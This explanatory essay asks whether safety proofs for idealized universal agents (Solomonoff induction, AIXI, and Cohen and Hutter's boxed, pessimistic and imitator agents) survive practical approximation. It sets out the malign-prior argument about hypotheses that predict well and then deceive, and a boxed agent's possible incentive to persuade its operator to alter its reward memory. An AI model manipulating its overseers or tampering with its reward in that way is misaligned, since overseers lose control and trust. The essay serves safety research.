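# Do safety proofs for idealized universal agents hold for practical approximations?

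## Universal agents, manipulative hypotheses and what approximation changes

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an ideal learner and decision-maker. It starts with every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program can express, updates its belief in each as evidence comes in, and chooses actions by working through every possible future. Ray Solomonoff published the part about prediction in 1964. Leonid Levin made it rigorous some years later, and in the 2000s Marcus Hutter combined it with planning in the agent AIXI. Nobody can run such an agent, because its calculations never finish. Theorists study it because its exact definition allows proofs, including some about safety. Michael Cohen, Hutter and colleagues have designed variants that provably avoid certain dangerous behaviour. Any machine that people can build must replace the ideal parts with approximations that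 need less computation, and the proofs may or may not hold for those approximations.

### Predicting with a mixture of hypotheses

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of bits, one at a time, and must give a probability for the next. A Bayesian predictor holds many hypotheses at once and gives each a weight, which is its share of belief. The forecast is the weighted average

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(x),$$

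where $p_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the next bit being $x$, in light of everything so far, and $w_i$ is its current weight. Before any evidence this is the prior weight; afterwards it is the posterior weight. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the updating rule. Multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the bit that in fact came, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.

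Here is the rule at work on three invented hypotheses and a run of ones.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | After three ones | After four ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ones (each bit is 1 with probability 0.9) | 0.250 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| Fair coin | 0.700 | 0.286 | 0.207 |
| Switching (same as "mostly ones" for three bits, then 0 with probability 0.9) | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.017 |

The MAP (maximum a posteriori) model is the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight. Here that is the fair coin at the outset and "mostly ones" from the third bit on. The weight of the switching hypothesis more than doubles over the first three bits, although its prediction for the fourth is badly wrong. Its ratio to "mostly ones" stays at one to five over those three bits because the two make identical predictions. Only the fourth bit can distinguish them, and by then the switching hypothesis has already lowered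 the forecast for that bit to 0.69, from the 0.77 that the other two hypotheses would have given by themselves.

Mixtures still have strong guarantees. If the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses with positive prior weight (an assumption called realizability), the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. A second result does not need this assumption. If each forecast is scored by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total score never exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by more than $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, where $w_i$ is the hypothesis's prior weight. For "mostly ones", which has a prior weight of a quarter, the excess is at most two bits over all time. The bound limits the total but does not restrict when the errors occur, which matters if some predictions carry higher stakes than others.

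### The universal prior

Solomonoff's proposal was to leave no computable hypothesis out. Fix a universal machine $U$, meaning a computer that can run any program, and give a string of bits $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and the sum takes in only minimal programs (those that no longer produce $x$ if one cuts them short). This is the universal prior, or Solomonoff mixture. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with about a thousand times as much. The same object, up to constant factors, is a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, recall. (Strictly, the average also has to include programs that may at some point stop printing.)

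With this prior, realizability requires only that some program could generate the data or compute the right probabilities for it. When the data come from a deterministic program, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The same paper calls the choice of universal machine a big open question. Program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be large, and for any given sequence some pair of machines will give probabilities that are arbitrarily far apart. The prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates a galaxy for a trillion years before printing its first bit gets the same weight as a program of equal length that prints immediately.

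The universal prior $M$ is uncomputable, but it can be approximated from below. One can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total each time a program $p$ prints $x$. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. But no general procedure can tell whether a program that has not yet printed $x$ ever will, so we never know how much weight is still to come. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals. The probability that a one follows $x$, for example, is $M(x1)/M(x)$. The totals grow at different rates, so the ratio can rise or fall as it converges, and Sterkenburg stresses that a later estimate need not be closer than an earlier one. He also points out that a computable rule for when to stop and use the current estimate produces a predictor that is no longer universal, because no computable predictor is.

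### Planning by expectimax

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict, so its hypotheses must cover the consequences of what it does. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, define a world-model as a function that takes the history so far and a proposed action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Weights over world-models change by the rule above. Given a mixture $\xi$ of world-models, the ideal way to plan is expectimax:

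$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,r} \xi(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(haor)\,\bigr].$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ an action, $o$ an observation, $r$ a reward, and $V$ the best total reward that the agent can expect from that point, with $V=0$ once the planning period is over. The agent calculates $V$ backwards, starting at the last step, where it averages each action's reward over the possible outcomes and keeps the highest average. It then does the same one step earlier, adding the value already calculated for each outcome, and so on back to the present.

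Planning takes an enormous amount of computation even when the probabilities are already known. Ten possible actions and ten possible pairs of observation and reward make a hundred branches at each step, so twenty steps make $10^{40}$. AIXI plans this way with a universal mixture as $\xi$. The boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues plans with only the MAP model, but it still needs the full set of hypotheses to find that model. They acknowledge that realizability requires the agent to simulate the entire world, alongside many alternatives to it.

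### How a universal prior could come to hold manipulative hypotheses

A manipulative hypothesis predicts well until a chosen moment, then errs in a way that serves some goal. The switching hypothesis in the table had no goal; someone wrote the switch in. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior contains manipulative hypotheses that nobody put there, and that they may carry a great deal of weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the fullest version of this argument.

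Xu considers the shortest program that predicts what a certain person will type next. It might simulate the person and the room, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Because running time isn't penalized and the early universe may be simpler to describe than a room with a person in it, simulating the universe could well take a shorter program, though it needs extra bits to specify where in the universe the typing occurs. The program might also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and output their predictions.

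That sounds extravagant until one counts bits. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells under a few fixed rules, takes only a handful of bytes to specify. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop and an instruction for which cell to read out would together need about 16 bytes, and he allows a range from 10 to 1,000. The evidence that somebody is making an important decision with the universal prior, on a particular machine, would by his estimate fill at least a megabyte. Any program that fits the evidence must account for all of that, and next to it the cost of a universe with reasoners in it is small. (These are guesses, and nobody has a way to check them.)

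Inhabitants of a simple universe could work out that their physics is a short program, and that what happens at certain easily specified places in their world therefore affects other people's predictions. If they care about what happens outside their world, they have a reason to put accurate predictions in those places. They can also concentrate their predictions on places where someone is about to act on the universal prior, whereas a program that simply simulates our universe has to spread its weight over all the places the data might come from, most of which interest no one. Xu supposes that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the universes they might predict, and about one decision in a thousand within those. This selectivity gives them an advantage in program length of 20 to 30 bits for the choice of universe and another 10 for the choice of decision.

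A manipulative hypothesis that predicts as well as the true one keeps its posterior weight relative to the true one, while less accurate hypotheses lose weight. It can then steer the agent with a single false prediction. Suppose an accurate world-model has posterior weight 0.8, a manipulative one has 0.2, and the agent must choose between action A, which yields a reward of 0.50, and action B, which yields 0.45. The manipulative model predicts the correct reward for B but zero for A. Averaged over the two models, the expected reward is 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B, so the agent takes B. Both models predicted the 0.45 it receives, so their weights don't change, and the false prediction about A is never tested. An agent that planned with only the MAP model would have chosen A, and a manipulative hypothesis could steer that agent only if it had the highest posterior weight.

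Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches to deception need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly, because the switch isn't written into the program. The program specifies a simple universe, whose inhabitants plan to predict well first and deceive later in order to achieve their own goals.

Other objections are harder to answer. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an exchange with Christiano, a critic argues that the simulated reasoners cannot discover which events in their world affect the program's output. The physics they observe depends on how the program computes, and is compatible with any rule for what it prints. In the critic's example, 80 instructions each have three possible output behaviours, which gives $3^{80}$ equally likely arrangements, and even very intelligent reasoners could only guess the right one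 by chance. Christiano replies that the reasoners only have to do better than an ordinary camera, whose makers gave no thought to the underlying program, and that a large civilisation can write its message in many places at once. The reply seems strong, but how many bits of advantage it gives the reasoners depends on quantities that neither side can calculate.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, argues that the reasoners cannot run the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does, because the prior is uncomputable and they live inside a computable program. If they study a computable stand-in instead, they need to simulate a world that in turn simulates their own, always with a delay, so the moment they hoped to influence may already be in their past. One commenter answers that the reasoners could have influence without a full simulation,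 just as an expert adviser can guess how a government will weigh its advisers without building a copy of the government. That is plausible for broad strategy, but it is less clear that rough guesses would be enough to pick out one decision and the exact bits that precede it.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, partly accepts the argument. He was persuaded because the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical thing inside the world it predicts. The true hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine rather than, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis about a universe full of reasoners who care only about decision-makers can leave out much of this information, because the reasoners' interest already narrows down the location. Wyeth finds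 no obvious flaw in the logic. But he lists what the hostile universe would need, including simple physics, life that evolves fairly early, vast computing power and inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes, and he guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". The argument thus shows that the prior could be malign, but informed people disagree about how much weight that possibility deserves.

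### Four replacements

A practical system departs from the ideal agent in up to four ways, and each of them touches a different step.

| Replacement | Step of the ideal agent that it replaces |
|---|---|
| Fewer hypotheses | The sum over all programs. The system considers a limited set, for instance programs below a certain length and running time. |
| Sampled or trained hypotheses | Exact updating of every weight. The system draws a few hypotheses at random in rough proportion to their weights, or adjusts one hypothesis by gradient descent (many small changes, each of which reduces the prediction error). |
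| Shortened search | Expectimax. The system looks fewer steps ahead, or tries out a sample of the possible futures. |
| Neural networks as models | The programs themselves. Each hypothesis is a setting of a network's numerical parameters. |

The term "approximation" is too loose for us to assume that a better approximation is closer to the ideal. Sterkenburg shows that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of cut-offs under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. We therefore learn almost nothing about a system from knowing that it approximates the ideal in this sense.

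The replacements also tend to occur together. Choosing a neural network of fixed size limits the hypotheses, and training it by gradient descent replaces exact updating. If a planner that looks ten steps ahead then uses the network's predictions, every step of the ideal agent has changed.

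## What the idealized proofs assume and what they show

Whether such changes matter for safety depends on which of the ideal agent's steps the proofs rely on. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors have published proofs for three constructions. The boxed agent eventually has no reason to influence the world outside its room. The pessimistic agent avoids causing events that have never happened before, and the pessimistic imitator keeps an event unlikely if its mentor would rarely bring it about. All three assume realizability and calculate posterior weights exactly.

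### The boxed myopic agent

An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to seize control of the source of the reward. Cohen and colleagues tried to remove that reason with a sealed room and a short planning period. The agent runs on a computer in the room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent plans only for reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining rewards are all zero. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, the agent's rewards for that episode are already fixed.

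At the start of each episode the agent finds the MAP model and follows the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that has the highest expected reward for the episode under that model. In some episodes a mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions instead. The probability of such a query is

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information that the agent expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's policy. Formally, $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected KL divergence (a measure of how strongly one probability distribution departs from another) from the beliefs that the agent would hold after the mentor's episode to the beliefs it holds now.

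The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. This makes the expected sum of the squared query probabilities finite, and queries become rare. Because the proof assumes realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy, the joint posterior weight of the true pair stays above some positive floor with probability one. If the MAP model kept mispredicting the results of the mentor's policy by a fixed amount, the agent would still expect to learn something from the mentor, and the query probability could not fall to zero. The MAP model must therefore become accurate about the results of the mentor's policy, and a similar result holds for the agent's own policy.

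In the long run, then, the agent earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. This conclusion also depends on exact planning, which makes the agent's policy the best one available under the MAP model. Under that model, the agent's policy therefore earns at least as much as the mentor's.

That result is about competence, and safety needs a separate argument. Cohen and colleagues warn against concluding that the agent is harmless just because a causal diagram of the set-up has no chain of arrows from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. The agent plans with its own world-model, which may not match the diagram. One model might equate reward with the number the operator enters, and another with the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models predict the same rewards, so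 the agent cannot tell from ordinary experience which is correct. But under the memory-cell model, the agent could gain by persuading the operator to start some process outside the room that later changes the cell.

### A prior that penalizes memory

Since the evidence cannot distinguish the two models, the prior has to. In the prior that Cohen and colleagues designed, each world-model is a program with two strips of working memory. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. During an episode the program can use only the other strip, which has $\ell$ cells. It can therefore compute between episodes what has happened outside, and treat the outside world as frozen while an episode runs. The memory-cell model can't do this, because it must output each reward during the episode and so would have to compute in those $\ell$ cells what the operator will do later.

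The prior weight of program $k$ with $\ell$ cells is proportional to

$$g_k\,\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $g_k$ stands for whatever part of the weight depends on the program itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, every additional cell divides the weight by ten. A later version of the proof, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also counts the program's internal states as memory, because doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding a cell.

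According to Lemma 1 of the original paper, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches one that, from some episode onwards, the MAP model never uses more in-episode memory than the true model.

1. Combine all the models that use more memory than the truth into a single mixture, and give it the sum of their weights.
2. If any one of these heavier models is the MAP model, the mixture must have at least as much posterior weight as the truth. The data must then have favoured the mixture by enough to cancel the truth's head start in the prior.
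3. The data come from the truth, so this rarely happens. The probability that the data favour the mixture by a factor of $c$ or more infinitely often is at most $1/c$.
4. Choose $\beta$ so small that the truth's head start is greater than $c$. The probability that heavier models keep returning as the MAP model is then below $1/c$, and $c$ can be as large as we like.

If the factors $g_k$ add up to one and the true program's own factor is $g$, the heavier models together have $\beta/((1-\beta)g)$ times the true program's prior weight. For the true program to start with 100 times their combined weight, $\beta$ must be about $g/100$, which is roughly $10^{-303}$ for a true program of 1,000 bits with $g = 2^{-1000}$. With a penalty this severe, an inaccurate model that uses one cell less than the true program gains an advantage of about 1,007 bits from the memory penalty alone, and the agent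 needs that much more evidence before the true program can outweigh it. The lemma is only about the limit, so it holds however long this takes.

### From small models to benign ones

Lemma 1 rules out models that use a lot of memory, but such models are not necessarily dangerous. The proof needs two definitions and an assumption to connect memory use with danger.

A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if, given the history so far and the policy the agent is following, the probability it assigns to any future event is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. This condition is demanding because it covers the whole infinite future, but it does not cover what would happen if the agent acted differently.

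A world-model is benign if its rewards correspond to some feature of the real world that does not depend on how the agent's actions in the same episode affect the outside world. This correspondence must hold for every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent never tries. The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the later contents of the memory cell are not, because the agent's actions could change them through the outside world.

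The Space Requirements Assumption, which links the two, is that for small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more in-episode memory than the truth. Intuitively, any accurate model has to represent the room, and representing the outside world as well takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues do not derive the assumption from anything more basic. They offer preliminary data on the memory of game-playing networks, but say the data don't settle whether the assumption is true.

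Theorem 5, on eventual benignity, now takes only a few lines. By an earlier result of Hutter's, which needs realizability, the MAP model eventually becomes and stays $\varepsilon$-accurate. If it were not benign at some later episode, it would use more memory than the truth, by the Space Requirements Assumption. But by Lemma 1 it eventually stops doing so, with a probability that approaches one as $\beta$ shrinks. Hence

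$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\bigl[\text{from some episode on, the MAP model is always benign}\bigr] = 1.$$

An agent that plans exactly with a benign model expects no gain from changing the outside world, so Cohen and colleagues call it unambitious. The proof also assumes that the room is sealed and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

The theorem gives no bound on when the safe period begins, and Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims about the time before it. They expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends the reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, since the mentor can demonstrate the effect of opening the door, but the order in which the agent learns these things is a conjecture.

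The definition of "benign" also does not exclude every form of manipulation. For example, a model might predict the operator's rewards correctly, except that it falsely predicts zero whenever the screen shows one particular answer. This model appears to satisfy the definition, because "the operator's reward, or zero if that answer is on the screen" is a feature of the room. It could steer the agent away from a good answer for as long as neither the agent nor the mentor gives that answer. The theorem rules out only a lasting incentive to act on the outside world for the sake of reward.

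### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the room and the episodes. Its agent plans for an unlimited future, discounting later rewards, and relies on a worst-case calculation for safety. In this paper, $\beta$ is the share of belief that the agent takes into account, and safety improves as it approaches one. This differs from the boxed agent's $\beta$, which is the penalty for each cell of memory and makes the agent safer as it approaches zero.

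The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a set, starting from the top, until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set, $h$ the history, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h)$ the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is correct.

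In the earlier choice between action A, worth 0.50, and action B, worth 0.45, a manipulative model with a weight of 0.2 falsely predicted zero for A. With $\beta = 0.9$, the set includes both that model and the accurate one. The worst case is zero for A and 0.45 for B, so a pessimistic agent takes B, as an averaging agent would. A low enough prediction from any model in the set can therefore make a pessimistic agent reject an action, but no model can make an action look better than the rest of the set allows, because a high prediction cannot raise the minimum.

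The agent can remove false vetoes by querying the mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and uses the pair to calculate what the mentor would earn. It queries if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose that in the example the agent queries and the mentor takes A. The manipulative model predicted a reward of zero, but the actual reward is 0.50, which removes the false veto.

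In the long run this is enough for the agent to match the mentor. With probability one,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \bigl[V_{\mu}^{\pi^{\beta}}(h_{<t}) - V_{\mu}^{\pi^{m}}(h_{<t})\bigr] \ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment, $h_{<t}$ the history before step $t$, and $\pi^{m}$ the mentor's policy. The probability of a query also goes to zero.

The proof starts from realizability, which ensures that each false model either loses its weight or comes to predict the consequences of the agent's actions correctly. All the models in the set therefore eventually agree about those consequences. If the mentor's policy nevertheless stayed better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep querying often enough to learn what happens after one step of that policy, then after two, and so on. Any remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where rewards count for too little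 to add up to that amount, which is a contradiction. The argument gives no rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter point out that a bound on total losses is impossible because general environments may contain traps, meaning mistakes that nobody can undo.

### Events without precedent

The agent's main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has not happened yet. $E$ might be a catastrophe that the designers cannot define or would not recognize at once. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its prior weight. The theorem is then equivalent to

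$$P\bigl[\text{the agent's own action is the first to cause } E\bigr] \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million and we want the probability to be at most 1%, we need $\beta = 1 - 10^{-8}$.

The proof depends on keeping $\mu_E$ in the set. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the true environment make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The true environment is also unlikely to lose much weight. On data from that environment, the expected value of the reciprocal of its posterior weight does not rise, so the probability that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of $c$ is at most $1/c$. If $\beta$ is close enough to one, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays in the set throughout. Any policy whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers a policy with a positive worst case if one exists, and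 otherwise it queries.

$\mu_E$ has the same form as a manipulative hypothesis, yet the proof needs such a model for every catastrophe that we would like the agent to avoid. Cohen and Hutter include these models by admitting all world-models that run within certain limits on time and memory, so the designers don't have to list the catastrophes themselves. If a program within suitable limits can recognize $E$, one can add it to the true model as a detector and still stay within the limits. A designer who kept only the most plausible models might well discard $\mu_E$, because it is false and more complicated than the true model.

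The theorem does not prevent the mentor from causing $E$, and it does not protect against a second occurrence. It also does not guarantee that the agent will behave like the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the pessimistic agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so someone who tests whether its actions come from a fair coin will eventually become 99% certain that they do not.

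This certainty would arise with only some small probability if the mentor alone were in charge, but with the agent it arises with probability one. For $\beta$ near one, the agent itself is still unlikely to take the final step. The mentor must usually take it, with an ordinary toss that happens to come up heads. An agent can thus bring about most of the conditions for an unprecedented event without violating the theorem.

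### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, 2022) removed reward altogether, to keep the whole course of events close to what the mentor would have produced. Their learner only tries to act as the mentor would, in an environment that never restarts. Its hypotheses are policies the mentor might be following, and it updates their weights only after querying the mentor, because it doesn't see the mentor act at other times.

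The learner takes seriously a top set of policies. Rank the policies by posterior weight, and let $\pi_n$ be the one in place $n$. For a chosen number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the top set is

$$\Pi^{\alpha}_{h} = \Bigl\{\pi_n :\ w(\pi_n \mid h) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h)\Bigr\}.$$

A policy belongs to the set if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. Suppose four policies have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The second qualifies, because 0.30 is more than a tenth of 0.90. The third fails, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, and the fourth fails too. The set contains at most $1/\alpha$ policies.

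The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator queries with the remaining probability, $\theta$. In the example below, the first policy is the mentor's own.

| | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (the mentor's) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
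| Imitator acts by itself (the minimum) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mentor acts after a query ($\theta = 0.30$) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Total probability of the action | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The total for "right" is 1.3 times the mentor's probability of 0.20, which is the maximum factor of $1+\theta$. If the mentor's policy is in the top set, no total can exceed this bound, because the minimum is at most the mentor's probability and the queries add $\theta$ times that probability. A manipulative policy in the set can force a query by lowering the minimum, but it cannot raise the probability of an action that the mentor would rarely take. Each query it forces also provides evidence that can count against it.

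Everything then depends on keeping the mentor's policy in the set. Let $w$ be its prior weight. The argument about one divided by the posterior weight applies again, and shows that the posterior weight ever falls to $\alpha$ or below with probability at most $\alpha/w$. While the weight is above $\alpha$, the policy is certainly in the set, since the sum in the definition is never more than one. Therefore

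$$P\bigl[\text{the mentor's policy is always in the top set}\bigr] \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w},$$

and choosing $\alpha \le \delta w$ makes this probability at least $1-\delta$. With a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta = 1\%$, $\alpha$ must be $10^{-8}$ or less.

In practice nobody knows $w$, because the designers don't know the mentor's policy exactly, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general advice for estimating $w$. They suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the imitator takes over, so that the mentor's policy gains weight. They note that this works to the extent that rival policies disagree with the mentor during that period. A manipulative policy that acts like the mentor until the imitator takes over keeps its weight relative to the mentor's policy.

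### Fewer queries and rare events

An imitator that always queried would copy the mentor perfectly and be useless. The following theorem excludes that:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^{3}\Bigr] \le s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the query probability at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. A finite sum of cubes still permits infinitely many queries, but they become less and less frequent. Query probabilities of $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, would satisfy such a bound, though the expected number of queries would grow without limit.

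The proof first considers a learner that sees every symbol of a sequence and predicts with the weighted average of its top $n$ models. Its expected total squared error is at most $6/w+3$. Comparing the averages of the top $n$ and the top $n-1$ models isolates the prediction of model $n$. If that model holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight, its squared error is at most on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ times the averages' errors. There are at most $1/\alpha$ such models, which gives the factor $\alpha^{-3}$. Once they are all close to the truth, they are also close to one another, so their minimums add up to nearly one and $\theta$ is small. The imitator, however, learns only when it queries, so each squared term gains another factor of $\theta$ and becomes a cube.

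The last theorem carries this over from single actions to whole courses of events. It needs a condition called fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts differently according to whether the imitator or the mentor chose an action. Let $B$ be some bad event within the first $t$ steps, and let $q$ be its probability if the mentor acts throughout. Let $p$ be the probability that, with the imitator in charge, $B$ happens and the mentor's policy has stayed in the top set. At each step the imitator can multiply the probability of a history by at most $1+\theta$. Multiplying these factors together, and using the bound on the cubes to limit their size, gives

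$$p\; e^{-(t^{2}s/p)^{1/3}} \le q.$$

(The published theorem solves this for $p$ and is harder to read.) As $q$ goes to zero, $p$ must too, however bad the event is. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that a mistake could do only limited harm and that the environment restarts.

The bound on $p$ falls very slowly as $q$ decreases. With two actions, a prior weight of one tenth for the mentor's policy, and $\alpha = 0.001$, the formula guarantees a $p$ below 1% over a single step only if $q$ is below about $10^{-16{,}000}$. Since $1+\theta$ is never more than two, $p$ is also at most $2^{t}q$, and with these numbers the published bound improves on this simpler one only after some 150 trillion steps. The theorem establishes that a guarantee of this kind exists, but its constants are useless for engineering.

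Also, $p$ counts only the cases in which the mentor's policy stays in the top set, so the full probability of the bad event may be larger by up to $\delta$. If the mentor would cause a disaster with a probability of one in a billion, a $\delta$ of 1% dominates the guarantee. Reducing $\delta$ means reducing $\alpha$, and reducing $\alpha$ by some factor increases $s$ by the cube of that factor.

Limiting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable, unlike the boxed agent, which uses the full set of programs. But the mentor's policy must be one of those linear-time programs. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

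### Where each assumption enters

The pessimistic constructions need less weight on the true model than the boxed agent does. The boxed agent plans with a single model, so an accurate model that is slightly less probable gives it no protection. A pessimistic agent or imitator can tolerate a manipulative hypothesis with far more weight than the true one, provided that the models the proof relies on stay in the set. Their safety bounds also apply from the first step, whereas the boxed agent's holds only eventually. However, they have to track models with very small weights, and an approximation that drops one of these models for a single step loses the guarantee at that step.

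One common approximation replaces the set of plausible hypotheses with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The threats in the last column below are inferences from the proofs, not experimental findings.

| Assumption | Proof step that uses it | Practical replacement that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment or mentor policy has positive prior weight (all three) | The boxed agent's MAP model becomes accurate. For the pessimistic agent and imitator, the truth's posterior weight probably never collapses. | Fewer hypotheses, or networks of fixed size. The truth may not be among them. |
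| Posterior weights are exact (all three) | The agent finds the MAP model, or decides which models belong in the set. | Sampling or gradient descent, which may miss a model that the proof needs. |
| Prior weight falls by a factor of $\beta$ per memory cell (boxed agent) | Lemma 1 excludes models that use more memory than the truth. | A network of fixed size. It uses the same memory at every setting of its parameters, so the penalty cannot separate them. |
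| Space Requirements Assumption (boxed agent) | Theorem 5 derives a contradiction from an accurate model that is not benign. | Small approximate models. If none is exactly right, the truth's memory no longer sets the limit. |
| Planning within the episode is exact (boxed agent) | The agent matches the mentor, and a benign model leaves it no reason to act on the outside world. | Shortened search, whose errors may favour actions that the model itself would not recommend. |
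| For each event $E$, some model gives zero reward after $E$ (pessimistic agent) | Causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. | Fewer hypotheses, or a small ensemble with no such model in it. |
| Worst-case values are exact (pessimistic agent) | The agent rejects actions worth zero and compares its prospects with the mentor's. | Shortened search, which overlooks distant rewards, or learned estimates, which may put a small positive number in place of zero. |
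| $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$ times the mentor policy's prior weight (imitator) | The mentor's policy stays in the top set with probability $1-\delta$. | An ensemble, which has no explicit prior weights from which to calculate $\alpha$. |
| Queries always remain possible (pessimistic agent and imitator) | Disagreement or a worst case of zero leads to a query, and the query to learning. | Training that ends before deployment. |
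| Fairness (imitator) | The factor of $1+\theta$ per action carries over to whole histories. | None of the four replacements. Fairness fails if people respond differently to a machine. |

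## The view that guarantees carry over to good approximations

Cohen and colleagues did not design the boxed agent to run on a real computer. They call it "wildly intractable" and attribute this to the realizability assumption. They compare the agent to minimax, the exact method for games such as chess, in which a player works backwards from every possible ending and picks the move with the best worst case. Minimax would take far too long on a full game of chess. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, uses the same basic approach but searches only selected moves and estimates who is winning with a neural network. Cohen and colleagues argue that one could not conceive of AlphaZero before minimax, and that safety may also have to be solved in theory first.

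They start with an agent that can't be built because they consider "future AI" too vague a concept to prove anything about, and without a definite algorithm in its place, all safety design would be hand-waving. They hope that once people have a practical general-purpose AI, its designers could add the features that made the boxed agent safe, "with proper analysis and justification".

That condition still requires a lot of work, as the comparison with minimax shows. Minimax never loses a position it could have drawn, but AlphaZero has no such guarantee, and its developers learned how strong it was by having it play. Playing many games tests strength well, but a good record is weak evidence about whether a hypothesis is manipulative.

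Cohen put a similar limit on his own result in 2021, when he announced the pessimistic imitator in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A reader worried that neural networks trained the same way would share errors. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed a solution only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)". But in the comments, he and the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave reasons to think the approach could work for practical learners too. Their main opponent was Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal it was trained on.

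### Competence and sample complexity

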